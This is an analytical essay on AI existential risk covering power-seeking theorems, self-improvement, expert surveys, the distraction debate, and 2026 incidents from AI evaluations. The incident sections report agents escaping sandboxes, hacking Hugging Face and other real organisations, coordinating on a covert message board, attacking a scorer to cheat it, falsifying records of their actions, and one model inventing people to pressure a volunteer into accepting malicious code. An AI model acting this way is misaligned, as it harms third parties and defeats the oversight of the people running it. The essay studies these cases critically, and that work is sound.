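Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. A state is therefore powerful if an agent starting there could do well under many reward functions.

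Since nobody knows what a future system will value, Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the possible states and count how often each choice is best. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and in 18 of them shutdown is not the best state. The theorem extends this to larger networks of states, where choices that keep more options open tend to yield more reward. Because shutdown closes off every option, agents would avoid it under most assignments of the rewards.

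Thorstad accepts the proof but not the conclusion that people draw from it. Avoiding shutdown would make a hostile system harder to stop, but the theorem gives no reason to expect hostility, since an agent that wants to save the whales also has a use for power. Thorstad also questions the method of counting states. If designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, the same method would imply that most agents would go there and stay. Either designers have an easy way to retire dangerous agents, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

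His most damaging objection is that training, unlike shuffling, does not assign aims at random. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her, but it doesn't follow that a man who helps her is lucky to have decent values, because his upbringing made him unlikely to harm her.

This objection weakens the theorem more than it weakens the worry behind it. If the way training shapes a system's aims is what matters, the case for expecting power-seeking depends on how reliable training is. Someone who thinks training is unreliable can accept everything Thorstad says about counting and still worry about power-seeking.

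Tarsney, replying to an earlier paper by Thorstad, defends part of the claim. He also assigns goals at random, but without assuming that the agent collects rewards over time. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that knowing this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. For example, an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't say whether control of a port or of a hospital would give it more power. Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome is at least as good as every other option, whatever its goal. Instrumental convergence may therefore be a poor guide to today's assistants but a better one to the systems people fear.

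### Whether AI could improve itself quickly

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion". Whether that happens depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If each gain is half the size of the one before, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. If each gain is larger than the last, progress accelerates until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take.

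The evidence so far doesn't settle which pattern would hold. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that improve its ability to make further changes. Such results alone don't show that general intelligence would keep accelerating. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into self-improvement of this kind, but outsiders can't easily check those results.

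Slow progress would not remove the danger. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand over more and more power as AI automates the economy, and that this could continue for decades without an intelligence explosion. Slower progress would, however, give people longer to notice mistakes while they could still fix them. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it remained controllable.

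### The checkpoints argument

Some critics accept that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but argue that people would have several chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, which would give it a reason to keep people alive until machines ran the whole economy. People could refuse to automate that far, or to connect AI to weapons. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers.

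Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. By definition it would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could make or steal money, copy itself to other machines, and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

This reply relies heavily on the definition. A system can plan better than any person and still need a chip factory that takes years to build, and nobody knows how large an advantage it would need to overcome such limits. Richards and his co-authors are therefore right to stress physical dependence. Schmidt's point is weaker, because a misaligned system that still needed people would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed them.

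The most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a system. It can work only if people recognise the danger in time and rival companies all hold back. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI models have gained abilities that were hard to predict, and that no leading company joined the six-month pause requested in the open letter of March 2023. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter.

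The companies' position has shifted since then. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Altman agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this isn't enough. He thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's cooperation, and that any of them could stop on its own.

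Even if every checkpoint failed, some people might survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone. This is a good objection to confident predictions of extinction, but a weaker one to existential risk in general, because survivors who could never regain control of their future would also have lost most of humanity's prospects. However, Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Adam Bales arguing that some kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

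### When experts expect human-level AI

Forecasts about AI cover three separate questions: when it will match people, whether superintelligence will follow, and how likely a catastrophe is. A forecast that AI will match people soon does not by itself imply a high risk of catastrophe.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. In one question, it asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

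| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

When respondents to the 2024 survey were asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, their answer was 2098. Machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that these dates depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another doubt by reporting, on limited data, that forecasters have tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The AI Impacts series doesn't follow that pattern, since the predicted wait has fallen by more than half, though the last two answers are within that range.

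The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a newer forecast, from a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To meet the institute's demanding standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

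The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

News reports could easily leave out the assumption. Someone with the median expert's views would put the chance by 2050 at only 40 per cent, which is half of 80 per cent, and would put it at 50 per cent only by a date some years later.

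### Whether superintelligence would follow

Far fewer surveys ask about superintelligence. A system that met the institute's definition of AGI might still be far from superintelligent. The panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 give an indirect indication of its views on superintelligence. On average, experts gave an 11 per cent chance of a change comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5 per cent. Both groups thought an impact like that of electricity was most likely.

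Cybernews polled 103 researchers directly about superintelligence in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 20.6 per cent expected it in six to ten years and 12.7 per cent in more than 25 years. Another 5.9 per cent thought it already existed, so they may have understood the term differently. The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

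### The chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In the 2024 survey the median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 per cent, higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

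People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative, because Palisade used its own contacts and many of the interviewees were members of safety teams.

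Others give no number. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, cites arguments and surveys on extinction, including an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey.

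*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent if companies and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
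|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Panel of 272 experts | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025 to 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |

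These estimates are less comparable than they look. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents the panel's result as less alarming than Hinton's view on extinction, though the two concern very different events. The Los Angeles Times correctly quotes Hubinger on "the next decade", but its summary puts the danger in "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low.

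Who is asked matters at least as much. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to come, along with differences in wording and date. The AI Impacts survey has a similar weakness, since only about 10 per cent of the people it contacted replied. It probably also includes too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less in the venues it samples from.

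The survey's wording may also push answers up. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Portfolio mentions another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the survey's results, because someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

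Better surveys would not remove all of the disagreement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk. People must judge each step of the argument, and small differences multiply. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total of about 33 per cent, while someone who gives each step 50 per cent gets about 3 per cent. Neither figure would seem extreme for a single step. The calculation is only a rough guide, since a catastrophe might not need every step, and misuse could cause one without superintelligence.

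The estimates also depend on what people expect governments and companies to do. One reader of Hanania commented that some optimistic forecasters probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology, in which case their low estimates are not an argument against government action. To account for this, the 272 experts surveyed assessed each risk twice. With practical safeguards, the number of risks with a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five.

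## What current AI systems show about loss of control

People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to count, but in 2026 they gained smaller failures to study. Before that, sceptics could say that the danger was only theoretical. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that the catastrophe scenarios require three things that nobody had observed by November 2025: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that is both lethal and intractable. He classed superintelligence as a speculative risk and wanted governments to prioritise observable risks, such as job losses and the concentration of power.

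El Louadi also thinks people should be more sceptical because no intelligence explosion has happened in the sixty years since Good described one. But that absence is informative only if there was reason to expect an explosion. For most of those years, computers couldn't write a working program by themselves, so nobody would have expected them to redesign themselves. The last few years matter much more, and El Louadi concedes that his data, which end in 2025, don't rule out later acceleration.

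### AI systems that do AI research

El Louadi's best evidence on self-improvement is that people made every major advance in AI between 2023 and 2025, while gains in self-improvement experiments levelled off after a cycle or two. His two charts are less convincing. One shows smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that links computing power to performance. Such a line could stay smooth even if AI systems had begun to improve themselves. The other shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, so part of the fall comes from the exam's scoring limit.

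The most direct evidence since then comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of development.

These findings are compatible. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain is probably smaller, because people still supervise Claude's work and experiments take time to run. Without those delays, AI would still have to do half the work to double the pace of research, and 90 per cent to increase it tenfold.

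Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs outside confirmation. Even if accurate, it doesn't amount to recursive self-improvement, the self-sustaining cycle that Good described. El Louadi's claim about this precursor therefore still stands. However, he supported it by arguing that people control every stage of AI development, and that argument is weaker than it was a year ago.

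### The attack on Hugging Face

El Louadi's other two precursors concern how AI systems behave. The most revealing case so far is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It also wasn't running the software it uses elsewhere to check the reasoning models write out as they work.

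The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways around the isolation, reached the internet and began leaving one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took what OpenAI calls limited private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

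Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, a day after connecting the attack to its agents. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

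OpenAI also invited outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The main model was one that OpenAI had never planned to release. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

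Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were produced, and the attack did not help them.

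Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in.

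The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the list of questions in advance and could remove non-public information. The three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. However, they took no payment and say that, apart from cases they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not study the two questions that matter most for judging the danger from more capable systems, which are how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

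OpenAI's agents communicated without permission and probed their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to the company's main model. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the probing and that permitted teamwork on other tasks taught the agents to communicate. If so, this is a real and damaging example of developers failing to instil the aims they intended.

### The tests run by Irregular

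OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, provided the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

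| Model | Known damage | What the model did when the target appeared real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
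| Internal research model | Broke into one company's online application | Stopped |

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations involved, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

That reading fits the research model well but Opus 4.7 less well. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on, twice after concluding that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. A false belief is a weaker excuse when the model had good evidence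 against it and explained that evidence away. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 should not have gone to such lengths.

In a similar case, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during another Irregular test, including one with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google says that Gemini stopped itself each time. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

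Google confirmed the breaches only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. It said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By that standard, Anthropic would not have needed to disclose what its research model did, since that model also stopped itself. To judge how often such incidents happen, outsiders need to know about the harmless ones too.

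Meta has also disclosed a breach linked to an Irregular test. Meta says its model did not escape from a secure testing space or carry out an advanced attack. Irregular told ETV Bharat that the same problem was behind the cases at several companies and that it had since been fixed. The Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents are therefore not independent evidence, because one firm's faulty set-up made them all possible.

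### The UK government's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks.

Across ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The worst came from Mythos 5, which tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's volunteers to accept the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data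 leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI itself then disclosed the incident.

GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took the rest, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is far higher than the six in 141,006 that Anthropic found, but AISI counted any unauthorised action, while Anthropic counted break-ins. AISI's runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. So neither figure is a reliable general estimate of how often agents misbehave.

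AISI is unsure when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. It also admits that a mistake in some of the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed. The mistake does not fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent did the same even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a fitting name for a system that grants a wish by means the person never wanted.

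### The case for blaming the companies

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says it may be the last warning people get. Sceptics see a series of badly run tests in which companies removed protections from their models, told them to hack something, sometimes set them impossible tasks, and then didn't watch them closely enough.

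Plenty of evidence supports this view. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to serious gaps in how OpenAI monitored its agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

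The sceptics' best evidence is an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. When OpenAI gave a model the standard instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some tests. Anthropic likewise says that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. If this is right, companies can already prevent most such behaviour in today's models. But these are the companies' own findings, made after the event, and they may not hold for more capable models or other kinds of task.

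Negligence explains how the agents got out and why nobody noticed, but not why so many of them then did things they had themselves described as wrong, or why one invented people to deceive a stranger when nobody had suggested it. Negligence also doesn't make it less reasonable to worry about losing control of AI. People with that worry have never assumed that developers would be careful, and a company that overlooks warning signs for weeks in 2026 may do so again with a more dangerous system.

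### Incidents outside hacking tests

Several cases suggest that agents can misbehave even when their task has nothing to do with hacking, so the hacking exercises may not fully explain the behavior. One OpenAI agent broke into a national health database in Australia during a research task, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. The case became public in September 2026.

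On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics test for AI models. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language account based on reporting by BleepingComputer, traces them to an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs. The company had asked the agents for the official answers to problems that did not exist and told them repeatedly never to give up. Nobody had told them to hack anything or to pose as Epoch's staff, but they did both. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed the switch and got back to the real one.

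Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The experiment gives both sides some support. No one told the agents to hack, but their instructions to keep trying at any cost would have encouraged a person to act recklessly too.

A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder to attribute to pressure. One of its agents wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but is uncertain, so it can't be sure that it has fixed the cause.

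After the first two disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". By 30 October, Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, had listed 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents, and fewer than a quarter of the reports fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Manifold has a commercial interest in a long list. The list also combines very different events, and nobody knows how many times agents ran without trouble.

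### Strategic awareness and lasting goals

El Louadi doesn't define strategic awareness, but in Carlsmith's version of the argument, a system has it if it plans with a reasonably accurate understanding of what it could gain from power over people and its surroundings. The July agents showed a limited form of this. They collected credentials and access because these might be useful later, as instrumental convergence predicts. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small, successful tests of a way to do so.

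Their awareness was also poor in important ways. They misunderstood the scorer, got in one another's way and spent days on an attack that could not help them. According to Greenblatt, they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Still, "none observed" no longer accurately describes strategic awareness in AI systems.

There is much less evidence of lasting goals. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were pursuing their assigned tasks by means nobody had approved, and activity on OpenAI's message board dropped sharply after many of the runs ended. The practice of leaving notes came closest to a goal that outlived a single agent. The agent that started the board handed its research to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Such a goal lasts only as long as new agents arrive that have reason to adopt it.

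El Louadi could reasonably reply that he already counts "alignment difficulties" among the observable risks, and that nobody died. But he also says that standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude every year. OpenAI found that unauthorised behaviour increased during training, so the decline he describes is not a reliable trend. Nobody knows yet whether misalignment is intractable, because the companies have only begun to test their remedies.

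None of these agents was a superintelligence, and none came close to causing a catastrophe. Whether anyone lost control of them depends on how loss of control is defined. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. A United Nations scientific panel, cited by Hindustan Times, uses a definition that also covers systems people cannot reliably constrain. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, which rebuilt their message board within days of the company wiping it. But none of the accounts describes an agent that kept running after its operator tried to shut it down. OpenAI's agents stayed active for eleven days after setting up the new board because nobody at the company understood what the agents were doing.

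## Whether attention to superintelligence takes attention from data harms

A danger can be real and still get too much attention. According to the distraction argument, discussing existential risk from AI draws attention and resources away from present harms. In 2023 Blake Richards and his co-authors explained that this might happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what matters. An editor who sees rival papers covering extinction may put her only AI reporter on that story, leaving nobody to look at how long a chatbot company keeps its users' conversations.

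Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. It also says that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work deserves unprecedented investment. But their motives don't determine whether the warnings distract people.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues split the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, listed in the table. The second is that these effects, if real, distract people from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

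| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can support both kinds of work |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly, but academics, politicians and campaigners take part too | More likely their existing power does | It could |
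| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful | It could, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Evidence suggests otherwise | Evidence suggests otherwise | In principle |

The paper's best evidence concerns legislation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. If fear of extinction had dominated lawmaking, the catastrophic-risk bill should have done better than the deepfake bills.

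The evidence on companies is older and thinner. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 the head of Google publicly called errors by its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees reporting safety risks to regulators. Companies plainly do talk about future risks now, whatever the reason. Since 2024, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development, and six technology companies have signed a White House accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title.

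A lack of evidence that warnings raise investment also doesn't prove that they don't. ChatGPT could have caused most of the increase and the warnings some of it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their time cleaning training data, while someone worried about superintelligence might think that useless. The group concludes that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported", which is fair given the evidence they had. But one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk and has an interest in the distraction argument failing. The paper's examples therefore deserve as much scrutiny as a company's research on its own product.

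### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Researchers can easily test one part of the argument by showing people warnings about extinction and asking how they feel about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

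The researchers took real news headlines and opening paragraphs and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants saw five items about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. Depending on the experiment, they then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

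The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
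| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and in most comparisons did not reduce their worry about anything else. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also became more willing to believe that AI could cause immediate harm. This may be because a frightening story about AI makes people warier of AI in general.

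The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction. After adjustment, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. An attempt to reproduce the fall in the third experiment failed. The effect and p-value reported there imply that the true change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. The two experiments differed, however. Participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of risk, while those in the third rated all of them, and only the second included people in Britain.

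Across all groups in the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but about equal in impact. Most philosophers would call extinction far worse than a biased hiring decision, so some participants may have been rating how seriously they took each idea rather than how bad the harm would be.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. That wording is careful, because the experiments show the effect of five headlines on people who then answered a survey and can't show the effect of three years of coverage. The present harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, and their article gives no separate result for privacy.

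A larger limitation is that worry isn't scarce in the way that time and money are. A participant can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a newspaper has one front page, a regulator can run only a fixed number of investigations, and a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence has to find another day for data brokers. Voters could stay as worried about privacy as before while ministers did less about it.

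### What the public worries about

Polling supports Hoes and Gilardi's finding. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that majorities of American adults think AI is advancing too quickly and will put their personal information at risk. The Next Web puts the share who expect AI to make personal data less secure at 71 per cent. Pew asked its questions in February 2026, almost three years after the open letter calling for a pause, and the answers don't suggest that extinction warnings had made Americans forget about their data. But the poll came before that summer's break-ins by AI agents and the warnings of September, so it can't show whether those changed public opinion.

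Other surveys place data lower or leave it out. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a study by the website Clearer Thinking that asked about 16 possible problems. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the other 13. Scams depend partly on personal data, but voice cloning by scammers is a different problem from a company training on its customers' chats.

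Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time can call them all important.

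Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject. One line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been around zero. Better-written extinction messages might also score higher. The study also measured which message people found compelling, not whether anyone later signed a petition or called a politician.

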